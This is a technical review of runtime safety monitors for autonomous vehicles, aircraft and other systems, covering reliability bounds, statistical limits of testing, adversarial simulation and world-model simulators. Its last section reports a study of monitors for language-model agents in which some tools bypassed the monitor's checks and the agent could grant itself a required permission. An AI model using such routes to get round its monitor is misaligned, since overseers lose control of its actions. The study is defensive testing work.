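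The monitor needs only the part of the state that matters for the safety limit. The example network could tolerate one corrupt measurement when the limit applied to every cell, two when it applied to a single cell, and three when it applied only to the total load. Trusted sensors help even more. With three measurements that outsiders could not influence, the monitor could determine the state from those alone, even if the other six were all corrupt.

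The argument about identical readings also applies without an attacker. If perception software cannot detect white trucks against clouds, its output is the same whether the road has such a truck on it or is empty. Such accidental failures occur with some frequency, but engineers cannot measure it from the monitor's records, which are also the same in both cases. They can measure it only with independent evidence of what was on the road.

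## How much reliability a monitor adds, and how much testing can show

A monitor reduces the risk from a primary controller, but multiplying their failure probabilities usually overstates the benefit, because situations that cause one to fail tend to be hard for the other. The same is true of two perception systems.

### Why the probabilities do not multiply

Suppose that 1 per cent of situations are hard. In a hard situation each component independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and in all other situations neither ever fails. Each component therefore fails in one situation out of 1,000 overall. Both fail in 1 per cent of hard situations, or one situation out of 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than multiplying their overall failure rates would predict. This can happen even if the two components share no code and no designers.

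Littlewood and Miller gave the general formula in 1989:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = f_A f_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Here $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the probabilities that components A and B fail on a demand, meaning a situation that requires a safe response. The difficulty function $\theta_A$ gives, for each situation, the chance that a component developed in the same way as A would fail in it, and $\theta_B$ does the same for B. The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both components, and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. In the example, the product is 1 in a million and the covariance is 99 in a million. But *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) points out that engineers usually do not know the difficulty functions and cannot easily estimate them.

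Experiments confirm that separately written programs tend to fail on some of the same inputs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still see clear evidence that separate development brings some gain over a single version, but the size of that gain is hard to determine for a particular system.

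Testing cannot establish independence either. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure is once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the average time between joint failures by a factor of a thousand.

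### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by estimating the probability that the monitor has any dangerous fault, instead of how often it fails. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, and its assessors required only that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary one is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

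Call the complex system A and the simple one B. The reactor is in danger only if both fail on the same demand. If B is perfect, this never happens. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. With $q_B$ as the probability that B is imperfect, this gives

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = f_A \, q_B.$$

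The probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect because imperfection is a property of B as a whole. A fault somewhere in B is no evidence about whether a particular situation is hard. If B actually fails in that situation, however, the situation is probably hard, and A is likely to fail too.

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The true figure is probably lower, because a slightly faulty B would still catch many of A's failures.

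In this argument, B is "perfect" if it never violates the critical safety requirements, however long it runs, even if it has harmless flaws. A proof that B matches its specification does not make it perfect, since the specification may be wrong. One way to interpret $q_B$ is as the share of imperfect programs among all those that similar teams might produce for the same task with the same methods.

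Evidence that $q_B$ is small comes from formal proofs, thorough analysis and tests without failures. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the engineers must then replace B entirely. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of $q_B$ between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but concede that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

Assessors do not know $f_A$ and $q_B$ exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails in a test, for example, they may start to doubt the requirements that A and B share. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the probability $C$ of a fault common to both, and assume that such a fault always makes the system fail:

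$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\, f_A \, q_B.$$

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for $C$, which is also the recommended limit for common-cause claims in British civil nuclear power. Adding this raises the result of the example from 1 in 100,000 to about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both $f_A$ and $q_B$ to 1 in 10,000, the product would drop to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly more than 1 in 100,000.

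The primary controller of an aircraft or car acts all the time, not only on separate demands. For such systems the bound applies to rates:

$$\text{rate of missed failures} \le M_1 + r_A \, q_1.$$

Here $r_A$ is the number of dangerous failures of the primary controller per hour, and $q_1$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting them. $M_1$ is the rate of failures in mechanisms that the controller and monitor share, such as sensors. In Littlewood and Rushby's version, the monitor only raises an alarm and other systems respond, but in runtime assurance the switching rule and the backup controller must also be free of dangerous faults. If the monitor, switching rule and backup controller each have a 1 per cent chance of containing such a fault, the chance that at least one does may be as high as 3 per cent.

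### Wrong requirements and unwanted interventions

A monitor with perfect software can still miss a failure if its requirements are wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever was rated healthier. That computer had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both computers had failed. The requirements for judging a computer's health were wrong. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which relates directly to safety and would have given an earlier warning.

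On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor intervened when it should not have. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong concept for how well a monitored property matches the real danger. The match is better in some situations than in others, so engineers have to measure it as a reliability. The difficulty of each situation then matters again, so the simple product no longer covers this part of the risk. The same applies to errors in sensor data, especially when the monitor shares the primary controller's perception.

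False alarms have a bound of their own:

$$\text{rate of false alarms} \le M_2 + r_B \, q_2.$$

Here $q_2$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false alarms, $r_B$ is how often a monitor with such a fault raises them, and $M_2$ covers shared mechanisms. The primary controller's failure rate does not appear, because a false alarm can occur without the primary controller failing.

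Suppose that the primary controller fails once in 10,000 hours and that $q_1$ and $q_2$ are both 1 in 1,000. If shared mechanisms never fail, the monitor misses a failure at most once in 10 million hours. If a faulty monitor raises a false alarm every 1,000 hours, the bound on false alarms is one in a million hours, which is ten times the bound on missed failures.

Littlewood and Rushby multiply each rate by the loss it causes and add the results. For a fuel alarm that only makes the pilots work through a checklist, a modest claim about $q_2$ is enough. If a false alarm is dangerous, $q_2$ may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless tests show that $r_B$ is also small. The bound does not include interventions caused by deliberate caution, such as worst-case assumptions about other vehicles.

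### Nearly perfect monitors

An assessor who makes the most cautious assumptions may not be able to raise the probability that a monitor is perfect, even after an endless series of successful tests, according to Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. A long series of successes should make perfection more believable, but a monitor with a tiny failure probability would probably pass the same tests.

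They therefore introduce quasi-perfection. A monitor is quasi-perfect if its failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, a value so small that the monitor will probably never fail during its lifetime. For a reactor protection system with two demands a year over 50 years, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99 per cent chance of no failure. The bound becomes

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon(1-q_B) + f_A \, q_B,$$

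where $q_B$ is now the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in a million and the other values from the worked example, the result rises only from 10 to about 11 in a million.

In return, successful tests count as evidence. In one illustration, the upper limit on $q_B$ starts at about 10 per cent and falls to 4.7 per cent after 1,000 successful demands and 2.5 per cent after 100,000. It reaches about 1 in a million only after ten million, so the gain is modest for realistic numbers of tests.

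In a runtime assurance system, the primary controller creates many of the demands by issuing unsafe commands, whereas at a nuclear power station they come from the reactor. Retraining the controller can make situations common that were rare in earlier tests. A perfect monitor would cope with them, but a quasi-perfect one may now fail more often than $\varepsilon$ allows.

### How long a test would have to last

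Testing the whole system would avoid these assumptions about its parts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what such a test can show. They assume that the system fails at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer knows nothing else about it. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

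$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore 50 per cent. The chance of another 10,000 is 9 per cent, and the chance of another billion is one in a million. Engineers would need to test for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years, without a failure to have an even chance of another billion. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still last more than a century. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion with classical statistics.

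Repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not solve the problem. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it helps less. For one program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out requires another long period without failures.

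Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. If a car's true rate is $F$ deaths per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent at the human rate:

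$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

To support a claim that their death rate is low, a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have to run for 12.5 years, or about 275 million miles, without a death. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles without one would support a comparable claim about them.

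A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in less than seven weeks. But a company with that many cars on the road has usually deployed them already, so the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to deploy.

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), all tests behind a reliability claim must use the same version of the software. If engineers retrain a controller every few weeks, they have to start counting tests from zero each time.

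### Adding what engineers already know

These calculations do not include knowledge from design and verification. Bayesian statistics can include it, but normally requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate. When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which assessors can rarely justify.

An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference needs to state only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate meets a certain goal. The method then uses whichever distribution fitting this belief gives the least favourable result.

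Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. Let $g$ be the goal, $c_0$ the prior confidence that the car meets it, and $b$ the rate that the assessors want to claim. If there are no deaths in the test, the least favourable distribution gives the car a probability $c_0$ of having exactly the rate $g$, and otherwise a rate just above $b$. The number of miles needed for confidence $c$ is then approximately

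$$n \approx \frac{1}{b-g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-c_0}{c_0}\right).$$

Suppose that the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but the assessors want to claim only that it is at least as safe as they are. If they start with 90 per cent confidence in the goal, they need 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 per cent confidence in the claim. If they start with 10 per cent, they need 476 million, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. (The two kinds of confidence also differ in meaning. Kalra and Paddock limit the chance that an unsafe car passes the test, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that the car is safe.)

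No amount of driving without deaths can support a claim that the death rate is below the goal, because the assessors have expressed no belief about lower rates. After 43 deaths, the method would require about 79 billion miles of driving to support a claim that the fleet's death rate is 20 per cent below the human one. Kalra and Paddock's method would require about 5 billion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues also calculate how many miles a new version must drive when it replaces one that has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessors are 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million miles of its own to support the same claim. If they are only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. It needs more because the assessors' strong belief in the safety goal applied to the old version, and for the new one they have only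 the weaker belief that it is no worse.

All these figures depend on the assumption that each mile is an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where assessors doubt that assumption.

### Extending the claim year by year

Bloomfield and Rushby use prior confidence to explain how aircraft software can meet a target that nobody could test directly. If conventional assurance makes engineers 95 per cent confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and it then runs for $n$ hours without a failure, conservative Bayesian inference suggests that it will probably run for another $10n$ hours without one. Without that prior confidence, there would be only an even chance of another $n$ hours.

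Staged deployment reduces the initial testing further, because the engineers never have to justify a billion hours in advance. In the first year, only a few copies are in use, and they may run for 100,000 hours in total. A claim for that year needs 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies can complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support a claim for up to a million hours in the second year, and so on.

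Most of the confidence in this argument comes from the prior belief. If a system has a 95 per cent chance of being free of dangerous faults, it has at least a 95 per cent chance of never failing dangerously even before any testing, and the tests only reduce the remaining doubt.

Littlewood and Strigini show how difficult it is to become confident from experience alone that a development method will meet a very high reliability target. If the method has succeeded in all $n$ comparable projects so far, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability of success in the next project is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 95 per cent takes 18 successes, and each of those products must have met the target. Strong prior confidence therefore needs other support, such as a simple design that engineers can analyse almost completely.

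### Whether learned controllers qualify

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that learned components can receive this credit. It requires engineers to explain why a component meets its requirements in all circumstances, and they cannot do this for a trained network. Good test results show how often the network has failed so far, but do not justify believing that it has no dangerous faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* likewise does not expect a self-driving car's software to be free of faults.

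Zhao, Salako and colleagues are less strict, because their method requires only confidence in a low failure rate. Simulation and verification of the network could add to that confidence, but the researchers mainly suggest relying on simpler safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these subsystems by conventional methods.

A verified monitor can therefore restore much of the credit, provided the backup and its sensors are equally trustworthy. The strong prior belief is then about the monitor and backup, and the network's failure rate only has to be low enough for tests to demonstrate. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 3,000 representative demands without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails on no more than 1 in 1,000. If the monitor and backup together have a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect,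 the bound for the system is 1 in 100,000, plus failures from common causes. Demonstrating 1 in 100,000 by testing the whole system would take about 300,000 demands without a failure.

After retraining the network, the engineers have to repeat the 3,000 tests, but they can reuse a proof about the monitor if the proof does not depend on the network. The bound assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure, so it does not depend on which failures the new network produces.

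A target of one failure in a billion hours is much harder to reach. A network that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a monitor and backup with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. Demonstrating the network's rate would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, equivalent to 34 aircraft flying continuously for a year. Even then, multiplying the two figures gives one in a billion, which leaves no margin for failures of shared sensors.

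The credit also covers only dangers that the monitor can detect. Suppose a car's network causes a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours and a conventional braking system can recognise 90 per cent of these situations. The other 10 per cent still occur once in 100,000 hours, even if the braking system works every time it recognises a danger.

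## What simulated tests before deployment can establish

Simulation can test a controller and its monitor within hours in thousands of situations that vehicles would take years to encounter on the road. It can reveal failures before anyone is at risk. It can also estimate how often failures occur, but the estimate applies only to the situations the simulator generates, in the proportions it generates them.

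### The steps of a campaign

A typical campaign has five steps:

1. Engineers define the operational design domain, for example motorway driving by day in dry weather.
2. A program generates scenarios within it, drawing the behaviour of other vehicles, the sensor errors and other details from probability distributions.
3. The simulator runs the primary controller in each scenario, together with its monitor and backup.
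4. A scoring program checks each run for collisions, near misses and interventions by the monitor.
5. Engineers infer a failure rate from the scores.

Running each scenario both with and without the monitor helps distinguish the monitor's contribution to safety from the primary controller's. If a car completes 1,000 scenarios without a collision while its monitor is on, the primary controller may have been safe every time, or the monitor may have prevented a collision in 200 of them.

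Test campaigns also differ in how much of the real system they include. In software-in-the-loop tests, the software intended for the vehicle controls a simulated machine. This exposes programming errors and faulty connections between components. But timing measured on a desktop computer does not show how the software will perform on the vehicle's own processor, as Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out in *AI Sandboxes*, which presents a framework for judging test evidence. Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the real controller, and sometimes real sensors or actuators, to simulated surroundings, so engineers can measure actual delays, though any part of the machine that remains simulated may be modelled inaccurately.

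Replay tests the software on recorded situations instead of generated ones. In the simplest form of replay, the software receives recorded sensor data and proposes commands, but the commands do not change the data it receives next. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) calls this the causal gap. Simple replay can show whether a monitor would have raised an alarm, but not whether its escape manoeuvre would have worked.

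Some simulators let the tested car move freely while other road users follow their recorded paths. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the car behind does not react and may hit it, and the simulation would have caused that collision. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) uses this arrangement and includes two checks that the simulation itself does not cause failures. Each run starts 1.2 seconds before the critical event, and the planner replans about every half second, so the test covers only the last few decisions.

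### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Once engineers have ruled out a simulator error, a single reproducible failure refutes the claim that the system is safe throughout the simulated conditions, no matter how many other runs went well. A fault such as a reversed sign in the switching rule is real even if the simulated scenery is crude.

Runs without failures are weaker evidence. Kalra and Paddock's formula for road miles also applies to independent simulated runs. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability $p$ of a failure per run is

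$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003.$$

The campaign therefore supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3 in 10,000 runs. If each run simulates one minute of typical driving, that limit is one failure in roughly 56 hours of driving.

The calculation assumes 10,000 independent draws from the same distribution. If the runs are 100 nearly identical copies of each of 100 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent runs, for which the limit is about 3 per cent. Tuning the controller on the test scenarios also invalidates the limit, so Singh and colleagues recommend keeping some scenarios hidden from the developers.

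The limit does not account for scenarios that the program never generates. Suppose that one real journey in 1,000 includes an overturned lorry, that the car always hits it, and that the program never generates one. The real failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, more than three times the calculated limit. Another million simulated runs would lower the limit without changing the real rate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that their results reflect the real world.

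### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on uneventful situations. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a program to cause failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the goal as finding the most likely path to a failure. Likelihood matters because a crash is almost always possible: an oncoming driver can swerve into the car's lane at the last moment. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$, such as a gust, a sensor error or another driver's action, and $s_t$ is the state, the search solves

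$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure.}$$

The search program uses reinforcement learning. It loses points for every improbable disturbance and many more if the run ends safely. In some versions, the final penalty grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run, so near misses guide the search towards collisions. The program works without access to the controller's internals.

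Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They also searched for encounters in which the prototype failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. The same comparison can show whether a software update has introduced new weaknesses.

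A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. In *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) add that adaptive stress testing can miss isolated failures and tends to find similar failures repeatedly. They propose exploring widely with a fast, crude simulator and using a slow, realistic one where the crude simulator's results suggest danger.

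Until recently, most demonstrations used simple academic driving software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. The planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which puts the upper limit on the collision probability for this scenario and noise model at about 0.15 per cent.

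After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 further runs. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, caused a collision in about 3 per cent. Its noise was much more probable and its failures were more varied. The truck's brakes could not have prevented four of its nine collisions, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

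Both methods choose noise that makes collisions more likely, so neither percentage is the truck's collision rate. Warner and colleagues treat the noise model as an upper bound on the errors of any sensor that meets the requirement, but the model treats errors at successive moments as independent. A badly calibrated sensor could routinely produce errors of at least one standard deviation in the same direction at ten successive moments. Under the model, the probability of such a run is about 1 in 100 million.

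### Recovering a rate from a distorted test

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects the result. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in ordinary traffic, $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $I(x)$ equal to 1 if the car crashes and 0 if not. The estimated crash rate from $N$ tests is

$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

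Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in 1 ordinary run out of 10,000, and the tested car crashes in a tenth of these cases. The simulator makes the vehicle ahead brake hard in half of all runs, so 1,000 runs include about 500 cases of hard braking and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimated crash rate is $50 \times 0.0002/1{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000. This is the correct rate, and ordinary simulation would need 100,000 runs to produce one crash on average.

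The method becomes unreliable when a test changes many things at once, because the weight is a product of many ratios and a few runs can dominate the result. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this by changing the behaviour of at most one nearby vehicle at a time. Once a second, their program takes each manoeuvre open to the surrounding vehicles and multiplies how often human drivers make it by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the tested car. The vehicle whose manoeuvres have the highest total may then become adversarial, while all others behave normally and do not affect the weight.

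The chosen vehicle still follows ordinary human behaviour with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ratio $p/q$ for a single decision is at most 2, so a poor guess about which manoeuvres are dangerous cannot give that decision an enormous weight.

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars on 400-metre stretches of motorway, stopping when the crash-rate estimate was precise to within 30 per cent. Adversarial testing took about 87,000 tests for the first car and about 23,000 for the second, compared with 44 million and 141 million in ordinary simulation. The second car crashed in 4.6 per cent of the adversarial tests. After reweighting, its estimated rate was one crash per 1.54 million miles, or about 1.6 per 10 million tests, which matched the result from ordinary simulation.

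The estimate is unbiased only relative to the traffic model, which Feng and colleagues built from recordings of motorway driving in Michigan, in daylight and on dry roads. The model's drivers never brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half the deceleration possible in an emergency stop. Weighting the test results cannot correct for the absence of harder braking, because neither distribution contains it.

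A second weakness is that the test can miss unexpected failures, because the program estimates danger with a simplified stand-in for the tested car. If the real controller fails in situations that the stand-in handles easily, the test does not make those situations more common. A failure that occurs once in 10 million runs would then probably not appear in 23,000 tests, and the estimated failure rate could look precise but be much too low. Learned controllers are likely to have such failures.

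*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already used reweighting to estimate the crash rate of cars with a safeguard from tests among aggressive drivers. Later work has kept the basic approach. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) still uses the single adversarial vehicle and the mixture of natural and dangerous behaviour. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds error bounds that hold for a finite number of samples.

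Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages. Suppose a simulated car comes within 10 metres of another vehicle in one run out of ten, within 5 metres in a tenth of those runs, and so on until the sixth stage, a collision. The collision probability is then $0.1^6$, or one in a million. After each stage, the program slightly varies the most dangerous runs to produce the next stage's runs. With 1,000 runs per stage, it needs 6,000 in total, whereas a million ordinary runs would produce only one collision on average. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques, but they described scenarios with many variables as a key limitation.

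### Learned world models as test environments

Programmers wrote the rules of traditional simulators by hand. Many newer simulators are world models, neural networks that learn from recordings how a scene changes and generate what the car's sensors would detect next. (The term also refers to the picture of the surroundings that a car's own perception software builds.)

In February, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator for its driverless cars that generates camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, or replay a recorded drive with different decisions. The model learned from a very large collection of videos, so it can produce events that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. This helps with scenarios that a conventional generator lacks. However, the announcement gives no measurements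 of how accurately the simulated world responds.

Visual realism is a poor guide to that accuracy. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, warns that a video that looks perfect may show something physically impossible, and that a model that scores well on recorded data may drift badly once a controller interacts with it.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for such simulators:

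- The generated scenes look realistic.
- The scenes respond to the controller's actions.
- The developers state the conditions and the length of simulation for which the responses are valid, and the simulator detects and refuses other cases.
- Testers can tell whether the simulator or the controller caused a failure.
- Within the stated conditions, simulated results predict real ones.

A verdict from simulation would count as evidence of safety only at the last level. Oefinger and colleagues measured parts of the first three levels on two published models, Vista and Epona, using 400 clips.

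| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of commanded manoeuvres carried out | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest simulation with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video was closer to real footage, but Epona followed commands better. Even Epona's 3.2 seconds is short for testing a monitor, since a car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 4 seconds to stop. Both models also handled starting and stopping poorly, and stopping is the usual backup manoeuvre for a car.

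This weakness is likely because world models are trained mostly on ordinary human driving. The data contain few unusual actions, so a model may extrapolate wrongly when a controller takes one. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. A monitor intervenes in rare emergencies with manoeuvres that human drivers seldom make, so testing it depends on the predictions for which the model has the least training data.

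Some developers have compared simulated results with real ones. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) ranks six versions of a driving controller by dangerous lane changes and late braking. The simulated rankings were close to those from real vehicles, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The negative sign presumably means that versions with higher simulated scores had fewer problems on the road. With only six versions, a standard 95 per cent interval for the stronger correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.99, ignoring the sign. A correct ranking can help engineers choose between versions, but even the best version may not be safe enough. Bounding the simulator's error requires other methods.

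Developers increasingly use world models for training as well as testing. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes systems in which one learned model can be used for both. A controller trained this way may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for instance by following too closely because simulated cars stop more quickly than real ones. This behaviour would then also score well in a test that uses the same model.

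### Testing the monitor itself

A monitor may rarely need to act in ordinary test runs, so engineers inject violations. They can replace the primary controller's commands with dangerous ones to test the switching rule, or weaken the simulated brakes to test whether the monitor's model has enough margin. They can also freeze a sensor or delay messages.

In a simulator, testers know the true state and can repeat a run with the same random numbers but without the monitor. If the repeated run ends in a violation and the monitor did not act in the original run, this counts as a missed detection. So does an alarm raised after the last moment at which the backup could have succeeded. If the monitor intervened in the original run but the repeated run stays safe, the intervention counts as a false alarm.

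The two error rates need separate denominators. Testers divide missed detections by the number of runs that contain a violation, and false alarms by the number of safe runs. Test suites often contain similar numbers of each, but violations are rare in real operation. If a monitor catches every violation and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of safe runs, and 1 run in 10,000 contains a violation, about 200 alarms will be false for every correct one.

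Response time includes sensing, computing, switching and actuator movement. An average can hide dangerous delays. If a monitor usually responds in 20 milliseconds but takes 300 milliseconds once in 100 interventions, the average is still only about 23. A system moving at 20 metres per second travels an extra 5.6 metres during the slow response. Singh and colleagues therefore ask for the whole distribution of delays under realistic load. They also recommend injecting outdated commands and delayed execution when the test includes real hardware. An emergency stop offers no independent protection if its message waits in the same blocked queue as the controller's commands.

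To show that a monitor is valid, they ask for five kinds of evidence:

- the assumptions behind any proof
- records of when the monitor acted
- the results of injected violations
- response times
- tests of the limits within which the monitor is supposed to work

Their rule for combining evidence is that a claim is only as strong as its weakest necessary part:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d).$$

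Here $D$ is the claim, $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$ is the set of evidence types it requires, and $e(d)$ is the grade for each type $d$, which can be absent, weak, moderate or strong. Suppose a monitor has strong results from injected violations but weak evidence about its response time on the real computer. The claim that it will keep the vehicle safe is then at most weakly supported, and more simulated violations cannot raise the grade.

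Testers may leave the primary controller's perception out of the calculation only if the monitor does not depend on it. If the controller and monitor share a sensor, testers have to include that perception. The grades are the assessors' judgements, not probabilities, and even strong grades throughout would not prove that the system is safe.

### Monitors for language-model agents

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on software agents in simulated military missions. The agents plan medical evacuations or supply convoys by calling software tools, for example to choose a landing zone or share a patient's record. Before a call takes effect, the monitor applies it to a copy of the simulated world and blocks the call if it breaks a rule about places, timing or the content of texts.

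For each of the two mission types, the researchers wrote nine action sequences that led to a violation and nine harmless ones. With all three kinds of rule active and the stricter blocking policy, the monitor stopped every violation and blocked no harmless sequence. With only nine violations per mission type, the 95 per cent interval for the miss rate still extends to 29.9 per cent, so the researchers generated 400 random variations for each type. The monitor again made no errors, and the upper limits fell to 1.8 per cent for missed violations and 2.0 per cent for false alarms. These limits imply that slightly more than half of the 400 sequences contained a violation.

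Kekatos and colleagues also compared their monitor with MonPoly, an independent program that checks rules about the order and timing of events. Across the 18 evacuation sequences, both programs reported violations of the timing rules at the same six of the 32 time points checked. A third program, DejaVu, found five, because the version they used cannot measure elapsed time and so could not detect a missed deadline. The agreement with MonPoly is good evidence that the timing rules work as written, but not that they are the right rules. No independent program checked the rules about places and texts. The text check looks for fixed keywords, so it can miss a paraphrase.

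The random variations exposed an error that the handwritten tests had missed. In one group, the monitor blocked all 33 harmless sequences because two parts of the program looked up the same permission under different names. Attacks on the monitor itself revealed more serious faults. Three tools could place a patient's record somewhere forbidden without passing through the relevant check, and the agent could grant itself the permission that a rule required. Kekatos and colleagues fixed these faults and repeated all the tests. A monitor can thus score perfectly on the commands it checks while other commands bypass it.

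They then ran 400 complete missions with a planner whose script did not include the rules on sharing records. The monitor reduced the share of missions ending in a violation from 77 per cent to zero, but it also reduced the share of completed deliveries from 100 to 85 per cent. In the 60 missions that failed, no permitted destination was within reach.

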